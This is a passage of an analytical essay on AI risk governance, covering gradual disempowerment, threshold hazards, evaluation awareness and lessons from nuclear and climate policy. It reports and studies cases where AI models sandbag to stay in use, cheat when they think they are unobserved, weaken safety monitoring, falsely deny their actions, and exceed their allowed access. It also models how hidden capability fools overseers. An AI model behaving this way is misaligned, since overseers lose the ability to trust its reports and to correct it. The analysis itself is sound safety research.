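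Lost skills show how slowly such a stock can change. If a profession stops training people and 4% of its members leave each year, 66% of them will remain after ten years and 29% after thirty. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning some skills even before AI can replace them, because they will see little future in those jobs.

Most of the measures needed are still proposals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends unsupervised, and how complex laws have become. Governments already record the share of income that goes to workers, but wages may be misleading. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

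Researchers have begun to measure how AI affects individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula that compares how well someone could achieve their original goals alone with how well they can expect to achieve them under an AI adviser's influence. Neither paper shows whether a hospital or a government could still operate if its AI failed. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the loss of control until they had already given up authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment.

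### The threshold inside the accumulation

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The comparison fits the unemployment and manipulation in the scenario, which do harm as they grow. But the existential catastrophe happens only after a trigger, so the scenario also contains a threshold hazard.

Suppose the chance of a shock larger than $s$ in any given year is $e^{-s}$, and that a society collapses if a shock exceeds its resilience. If resilience falls steadily from 10 to 6 over 20 years, the chance of collapse in that time is about 1%. If it falls from 6 to 2 over the next 20 years, the chance is 46%. The first 20 years would probably pass without a collapse, and someone looking only at that record could not tell that resilience was falling.

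The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a similar point about banks in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but one that ran short could borrow from another. The system kept absorbing shocks, so no failures prompted stricter rules until it had become fragile. Vredenburgh is responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. If the risk accumulates, there may be no such accident until it is too late. Vredenburgh suggests testing the resilience of the whole system, as central banks now do with stress tests, but says researchers still have to develop such methods for AI.

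Vredenburgh also explains why a cautious regulator might approve every step. Suppose each of 500 decisions to deploy AI carries a separate 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A rule that forbids any decision with a risk above 1% would allow them all, though together they carry a 39% risk. To account for that combined risk, the regulator would have to judge the decisions together, and the precautionary principle has no rule for which decisions to group.

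Dependence on AI can also increase suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how steady progress in AI affects companies. In one case, companies mix people and machines and gradually reduce the human share. In the other, each company uses only people or only machines, and the human-only companies disappear abruptly once AI production becomes cheaper.

### Whether people would notice and stop it

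Some critics say these are social problems and have little to do with misalignment. Grey and Segerie class them separately as "systemic" risks, which can arise even if no AI system behaves badly. If misaligned AI means a system with aims its developers would reject, the critics are right, and evidence that AI causes accumulating social harm is only weak evidence that harm from misaligned AI would also accumulate.

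*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 essay, argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control. The essay describes the disempowerment of everyone by well-aligned AI as possible, but about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

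Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response*, a comment on the essay, that legal ownership does not guarantee real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter answered that English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradually. Charles I was executed after fighting a civil war, and James II was deposed. On this view, rulers would probably fight before losing control to AI, and the loss would look more like an ordinary takeover.

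The essay also argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf added that savings are less secure for people who cannot work, because they cannot earn wages if they lose their savings.

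Noticing a problem is also not enough to stop it, as the continuing rise in carbon dioxide shows. But an accumulating danger at least gives people time to argue about it, which an AI takeover might not.

People have struggled to agree on how much harm social media does. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give three reasons why accumulating harm is hard to see. No single dramatic event marks it, its causes are difficult to separate, and measuring it requires following people over time. Every post in someone's feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole keeps their view of the world narrow. One study found that adolescents' well-being rose with their use of social media in some cases and fell in others, so an average could hide both.

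Chatbots raise the same difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation and found no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have done so because they were already struggling.

Li and colleagues say social media shows what to investigate in AI but does not prove that AI will have the same effects. The experience with social media is a reason to doubt that people always notice and correct harm from a widely used technology. It is much weaker evidence for an AI catastrophe, because social media has not caused the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

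Accumulating harm may also interrupt the AI progress that causes it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will progress uninterrupted while people lose influence. A society with mass unemployment and a divided world economy might struggle to keep building more advanced AI.

### Capability and access together

The accumulative argument does not need misaligned AI, but accumulation could make misaligned AI more dangerous. Suppose a takeover becomes feasible when an AI's capability multiplied by its access reaches the strength of society's defences:

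$$C_t \times A_t \ge D.$$

Access here means the accounts, money, machines and authority that people have given the AI. Capability and access both start at 1, and defences start at 16.

| Capability | Access | Defences | When takeover becomes feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Stays at 1 | Stay at 16 | Year 4 |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Stay at 16 | Year 2 |
| Doubles once, then stops | Doubles every year | Stay at 16 | Year 3 |
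| Doubles every year | Stays at 1 | Double every year | Never |
| Doubles every year | Doubles every year | Double every year | Year 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why testing an AI's capability is not enough. In the third row, the AI stops improving after the first year but still becomes able to take over, because people keep giving it more access. In the last two rows, defences keep pace with capability, so the outcome depends on how much the AI's access grows.

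Concealment makes the threshold harder to see. If capability and access both double every year and the AI hides three-quarters of its capability, observers in year 2 will calculate the product of capability and access as 4 when it is actually 16. They will think takeover is still a year away when it is already feasible.

In this model, harm stays small until the threshold, so misaligned AI remains a threshold hazard even though access accumulates. An AI may be able to hide its capability and intentions, but people can record and limit the access they grant it. These measures help less if the AI can break into other computers and obtain access for itself.

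Late correction can still work in the model. If people cut access back to 1 just before year 2, takeover does not become feasible until year 4. In practice, they would also have to give up the work the AI was doing, and they could not wait too long. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that if people came to delegate work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would by then have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the decision.

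## What AI systems so far show about smooth progress and concealment

By late 2026 researchers had evidence on whether AI improves steadily and whether AI systems behave the same way in tests as elsewhere, though much of it was only months old.

### Task lengths and index points

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the models the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks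 with checkable answers.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

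Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests into a single scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The jump was noticeable but small compared with the roughly 30 points the best models had gained in the previous two years.

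Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which models one counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, described a "striking leap" in that model's scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could suggest a single step at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress looks more like a general acceleration. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

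### Why smooth scores do not mean smoothly growing danger

The index can rank one model above another, but its points don't mark equal steps in ability the way degrees mark equal steps in temperature. Gains in real ability could therefore be speeding up or slowing down even when scores rise in a straight line.

The time horizon does have a natural unit, but a single number hides how reliable a model is. Suppose a model with a time horizon of $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

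$$P = \frac{1}{1 + t/h}.$$

If $h$ is 27 hours, the model completes half of 27-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks shorter than 7 hours, and 98% only on tasks of about half an hour. The model may therefore be unable to reliably complete a plan that fails after one mistake, like the 100-step takeover plan, until long after $h$ exceeds the plan's length.

Real work is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and some of the tasks in the companies' records may have been impossible for any model. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2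 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met its standard for an employee.

The gap exists partly because developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures since 2024, but warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to verify. METR has begun to test some of these tasks. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised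 that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Differences in feedback affect when AI might become dangerous. A model that tries to break into a computer gets immediate feedback on whether it succeeded, so its hacking could improve as fast as its coding. A long deception provides much slower and less certain feedback, so skill at deception may improve more slowly. If a takeover required both skills, it would become feasible only when the slower one was good enough, but the smoothest progress curves measure the faster one.

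Tests can also become too easy to show how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. By November METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the latest gain on tests of biological knowledge modest, but he expects some future model to bring a step change and doubts that comparing each model with the last will reveal it in advance.

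### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) describes tests by Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% for evaluation awareness, and Chinese models had gone from almost none to near the American level within a few months.

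Recognition does no harm by itself, since a driver who notices a speed camera may already be within the limit. Anthropic therefore also looks for cases in which awareness affects what a model does. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine what was happening inside the model during each audit, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.)

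These figures come from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness of being evaluated made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

That omission matters a great deal. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 transcripts, find misbehaviour in 10, and find that awareness shaped a choice in 430.

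| What awareness did | Rate of misbehaviour without it |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affected misbehaviour | 1% |
| Prevented all misbehaviour in 430 transcripts chosen at random | 1.8% |
| Prevented misbehaviour in 430 transcripts where it would otherwise have been certain | 44% |
| Caused all 10 cases | 0% |

The third row is an extreme case, but a model might well recognise a test because the temptation looks staged. The fourth row is also possible. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that thinking about being evaluated made a model act covertly less often. But according to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, Google DeepMind found in 2026 that its Gemini model did not reliably behave better when it recognised an artificial scenario. It behaved less ethically when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a test of skill. *The Hawthorne Effect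 in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study, notes that models may comply with harmful requests more readily if they think nothing real is at stake.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that when Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its written reasoning, took covert actions and underperformed on purpose to stay in use. The same post reports that Claude Mythos sometimes recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

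### What one added line did

The most direct evidence about behaviour comes from a small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
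|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If each figure came from 50 runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Fable 5.2's less than once in 1,000 experiments, but one as large as Fable 5.1's about two times in three. Peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model whose cheating depends on being told it is in a test.

Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because such runs are expensive, it tested only the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier research. The line is also an unusually blatant clue. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model "Very, Very Paranoid". Fable 5.2 still cheated on a separate programming task whose flawed scoring system had not been built as a trap.

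The line may also have worked as an instruction. A model told that someone is measuring its behaviour could reasonably infer that it should behave well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest version of the instruction, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop similar to Fable 5.2's. Telling models that the benchmark measured speed would help separate the two explanations. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched should still cheat less, while one that follows the tester's apparent wishes might cheat more.

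### Agents that broke the rules

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic later raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because such incidents had made it less certain.

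OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*. It then disclosed two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation.

### Four explanations

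Behaviour like this could come from a hidden aim, but it has at least three other possible sources.

| Explanation | When behaviour should change or go wrong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | When the result could affect the system's future or its powers | The same changes where the system has nothing to gain |
| Learned test-taking | When something looks like grading, in whichever direction the grader seems to want | Changes only in tests that threaten the system |
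| Over-persistence | When a task is difficult or blocked, whether or not anyone is watching | Rule-breaking when an honest solution is easy |
| Measurement error | When researchers change the wording, the judge or the sample | The same result in independent experiments |

Measurement error probably explains some of the differences between published figures. Neo Research's 80% and Anthropic's 43% are not comparable, because they come from different tests and Anthropic counts only awareness that shaped a choice. Models' statements about their awareness can also mislead. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* analysed 32,000 runs of six models and found that the framing of a prompt predicted changes in refusals better than the models' expressed awareness did, though it found only correlations. Random error is unlikely to explain a drop from 34% to 7%, unless peralice made very few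 runs.

Over-persistence fits the British test, where the model was pursuing the goal it had been given. According to Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that all of Mythos Preview's worrying behaviour was of this kind, with the model trying to finish tasks by unwanted means and having no hidden goal. A model can over-persist knowingly. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* says that when the model takes reckless actions, its internal activity shows that it is aware of transgressing. Over-persistence can't explain why mentioning a test would change how often Fable 5.2 cheats, and it doesn't readily explain a false denial after the work is done.

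Learned test-taking explains more of the evidence. Much of a model's training consists of scored attempts, so the model does better if it works out what the scorer rewards. This would explain why Gemini behaved worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle, and a false denial could come from training that rewarded reports of success. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker describes a short training run in which the model became more aware of being evaluated, even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned evaluation. The speaker expects the same in any modern model trained this way.

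Muse Spark is the strongest case for a hidden aim. By Apollo's account, it identified its observers, predicted how they would respond to a good score and changed what they saw, which meets the definition of an adversarial agent. But a model may also write about wanting to stay in use because it has learned how AIs behave in human stories. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see it protect the same aim in unrelated situations, including ones that look nothing like a test. METR was not confident that audits would reveal such an aim. It rated its agreement with Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", mainly because of evaluation awareness.

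The evidence so far therefore favours learned test-taking as the explanation, with over-persistence behind many of the incidents. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that learns to recognise tests for ordinary reasons could use the same skill to protect an aim if it acquired one. Even without such an aim, the skill makes each passed test weaker evidence of safety, as in the earlier example where ten passed tests barely reduced the probability of danger.

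### What caught cases can show

Catching an AI system concealing something proves that concealment happens and that it sometimes fails. Muse Spark wrote down its reasons where Apollo could read them, and OpenAI discovered that its agent's denial was false. Both cases support Boaz Barak's doubts about perfect concealment.

The number of cases caught doesn't show how many were missed. Ten known cases would mean about ten missed ones if investigators catch half of all cases, but about 190 if they catch one in twenty. The missed cases are also likely to be the better-hidden ones, so the known cases may make AI systems look worse at hiding what they do than they are.

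On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the environments, and peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. Peralice nearly missed the cheating that did occur, because the model described its work so convincingly that when the automatic graders flagged a few runs, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. The numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the numbers in the model's code, but the differences were large enough to change what its solutions did.

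## Which lessons from gradual hazards carry over to AI

Peralice could check Fable 5.2's account of its work against the code it wrote. The people who made boilers and cars safer rarely needed such a check, because those machines did not report on their own behavior. Five of the methods that work for gradual hazards each depend on a property that misaligned AI may lack.

| Lesson | Property it depends on | With an unknown threshold | With concealment |
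|---|---|---|---|
| Track an indicator | The indicator rises with the danger | Shows movement, but not the distance left | Works only if the AI cannot alter the indicator |
| Correct course as harm appears | Early harm is small, visible and reversible | Fails | Fails |
| Cap the total | People can count what is building up | Works if the cap happens to be below the threshold | Works for computing hardware, not for ability |
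| Price the harm | Whoever causes the harm can pay for it | Works only as a charge on risk, paid in advance | Weakened, because nobody bills for hidden harm |
| Build institutions over time | The worst harm comes late | Works only if people start early enough | Mostly works |

Making corrections as harm appears is still the right way to handle most of what AI does wrong. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The method fails for an AI takeover, which does little harm beforehand and leaves nobody able to correct it afterward.

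Whether a cap would work is more open to dispute. A carbon budget limits total emissions, but the closest proposal for AI limits a share of computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to use at most 15% of their computing for research that makes AI more capable. In one of their illustrations, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Capability would still grow, but more slowly. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and say this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. If the threshold is fixed, the delay only postpones reaching it. The delay helps if people use it to make the threshold safer to approach or to agree on something more lasting, as Larsen and Dean intend.

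*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a "freeze" as a level of capability above which companies may not use models for AI research. A freeze would be closer to a true cap, but an AI could understate its capability more easily than it could disguise the number of chips in a building.

Pricing works for carbon because each tonne does about the same harm and the emitter can pay for it. Suppose a company would gain £50 million by releasing an AI system that has a 1% chance of doing £10 billion of harm. The expected harm is £100 million, so the company shouldn't release it. But if the company has only £1 billion, it can expect to pay only £10 million in damages, and the release is profitable. After an AI takeover, no court could collect anything. According to Hatz's (2025) review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, nuclear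 law addresses part of this problem by making the plant's operator liable and requiring insurance or a government guarantee. An insurance premium prices risk before any harm occurs, but an insurer that knows only how an AI behaves in tests may set the premium far too low.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation as well as liability, and says obeying the regulations should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but is not enough on its own.

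Institutions can learn to deal with concealment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did after it missed Iraq's secret programme, though they learn slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Fire brigades and electrical codes came after fires and electrocutions had made people want them, but an institution meant to prevent an AI takeover has to exist before the harm that would justify it.

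### Cooperation near a threshold

Even if AI companies agreed on a limit, each would gain by exceeding it while the others held back. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a threshold can solve this problem if everyone knows where it is, because fear of causing the disaster then enforces the agreement.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this idea on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges and then chose their contributions. In one version they knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the others they knew only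 a range, and a computer picked the threshold after they had contributed.

Suppose the others are contributing enough for the group to be just safe. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €0.05, for a net gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range $R$ chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by $1/R$. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

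$$\frac{15}{R} \ge 0.95, \quad\text{or}\quad R \le 15.8.$$

| Threshold | Width of range | Results for ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
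| 100 to 200 | 100 | One reduced the risk by 7%, the rest not at all | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. Even in the widest range, each of the ten students would have finished €10 better off if all had contributed everything than if all had contributed only their cheap chips. Barrett and Dannenberg had found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not make cooperation collapse.

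Nobody can give even a rough range for the point at which an AI takeover becomes feasible, so fear of reaching it may not keep parties in an agreement. Somewhat better forecasts might not help either, since groups failed when the range was 20, just as they did when it was 100. An AI that hid its abilities would widen the range. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that agreements about uncertain thresholds need their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

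The formula also gives some reason for hope, because the dividing line depends on how much each player stands to lose. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the line would be at 105 chips, and full cooperation could be stable even in the widest range, although contributing nothing could be stable too. People who run AI companies would lose far more than money in a takeover. But AI developers disagree about whether a threshold exists, whereas the students all knew there was one.

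### Lessons from the concealment cases

An AI company might hide something from regulators, or an AI might hide something from the company. The remedies from finance and weapons inspection work better against concealment by companies than against concealment by AIs.

| Lesson | Property it depends on | If a company is hiding something | If an AI is hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside confirmation | Evidence that the concealer cannot alter | Works if a bad finding has consequences | Works only if the AI cannot recognise or influence the check |
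| Rewards for informants | Someone who knows and can talk | Works | Fails if no person knows |
| Control of traceable inputs | Inputs that are scarce and hard to hide | Works | Can expose unauthorised copies, but not a hidden aim |

Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators from METR work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Amodei gave a reason in September 2026, writing of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervision works only because government penalties back it up. His objection fits the inspection game, in which no rate of detection deters a violator who faces no penalty. Anthropic might lose customers or investors over a bad report, which is a penalty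 of a kind, but a company that admits inspectors voluntarily can also stop.

Rewards for informants are a good fit for AI companies because employees would often know if their company had skipped a test or disguised a training run. But employees can't report an aim that an AI has hidden from them. Another copy of the AI might know about the aim, but if it shares that aim, it has no reason to tell anyone.

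Computing hardware is AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that advanced models need specialised chips, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply. The comparison is limited, they say, because little can stop an openly released model from spreading, whereas reactors and centrifuges are easy to notice when moved across a border. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, according to research that Hatz reviews.

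Even so, records of computing may be necessary for enforcing almost any limit on AI development. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade most restrictions by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Under the scheme in the longer version of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), each company would account for all the processor time it used. If its chips could have run for a million hours, and its records show 930,000 hours of work and 50,000 idle, the company would have to explain the other 20,000.

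Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all a company's computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is still far below 64%. The same records might expose an AI that was running copies of itself without permission, unless it could falsify the records or run the copies on computers elsewhere.

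### Would people respond to a warning shot?

Some people who study AI risk expect repeated dangerous incidents to provoke a strong response, because people try hard to avoid being killed soon. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union had many nuclear close calls, yet neither attacked the other. Others fear that the response will resemble the one to climate change, where decades of warnings have not stopped carbon dioxide levels from rising.

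Nuclear history supports the optimists less than it first seems to. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no AI incident has come close to that. Even then, the first attempt at international control failed. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other. Hatz's review describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which governments seriously considered radical proposals. After a shock, governments may therefore be open to strong controls for only a few years.

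According to Ball, an AI incident helped persuade Amodei to favour slowing down, though he regards the 2023 call for a pause as premature. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system scoring them. Amodei was also persuaded by AI's growing role in building its successors. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but a hotline is a small response to the dangers Amodei describes.

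More incidents might not mean more pressure to act. If each incident has a 10% chance of leading to strict controls, ten together have a 65% chance. But if people get used to incidents, so that each has half the chance of the one before, ten together have only a 19% chance.

Warning shots come mainly from reckless or clumsy AI systems, so governments that wait for a convincing series of these warnings may also learn little about systems that are good at hiding.

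### Doubts about the comparisons

Many scholars think the nuclear comparison is misleading because AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies develop it, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, whereas an AI system that helps design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They would rather limit how countries behave than what technology those countries have. One precedent they use is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which required warnings of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement could require warnings of AI incidents or large training runs.

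Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, reveal that a method won't work, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. The nuclear comparison shows, for example, that inspection by weight won't work for software. But making a proposal easier to discuss doesn't make it more likely to succeed, and nobody can rerun the nuclear age to find out which conditions mattered.

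*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than the immediate effects of nuclear war, because AI disrupts global systems through complex chains of effects. The summary mentions disinformation and political polarisation, and warns that all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

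Nuclear winter is a good model for Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, including its weak point, since a nuclear winter needs a war to start it. It is a poor model for a treacherous turn, in which an AI waits for a good opportunity to act, because soot blocks the sun without any such strategy. Evidence that AI already spreads disinformation is also little help in predicting whether a more capable system would conceal its aims. People who disagree about whether nuclear war or nuclear winter is the better model may be thinking of different harms.

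### What current policies assume

| Policy | Hazard it suits | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks | A threshold that tests can detect in time | An AI that underperforms in tests, or a danger that nobody tests for |
| Incident reporting | Harm that grows through visible failures | A first serious failure that nobody survives |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | A danger that depends on speed | A fixed threshold, which companies would still reach |

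Under a capability-threshold policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and must strengthen its safeguards before going further with a model that has them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a related policy that requires companies to convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so Westover expects auditors to face strong pressure to accept poor ones. Companies could then carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

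Incident reporting has worked well in aviation and nuclear power. One study that Hatz reviews recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. This would make it harder to explain away an embarrassing event later. But developers can report only what they notice, and at least one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied what it had done.

In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would also limit how fast AI advances. Companies would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Limiting speed makes sense when a system can adapt given enough time, as the Atlantic circulation did under slow warming. With AI, safety researchers and governments need the time to adapt.

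A compulsory wait would also set a minimum time between models. In Boaz Barak's example, where each model takes half as long to train as the one before, ten models take 16 months. If developers had to wait 75 days before starting work on each successor, the ten would take about 38 months.

In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the delay would be much shorter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap on research computing, which slows progress at once, but would ideally combine it with a delay because the delay's benefits last longer.

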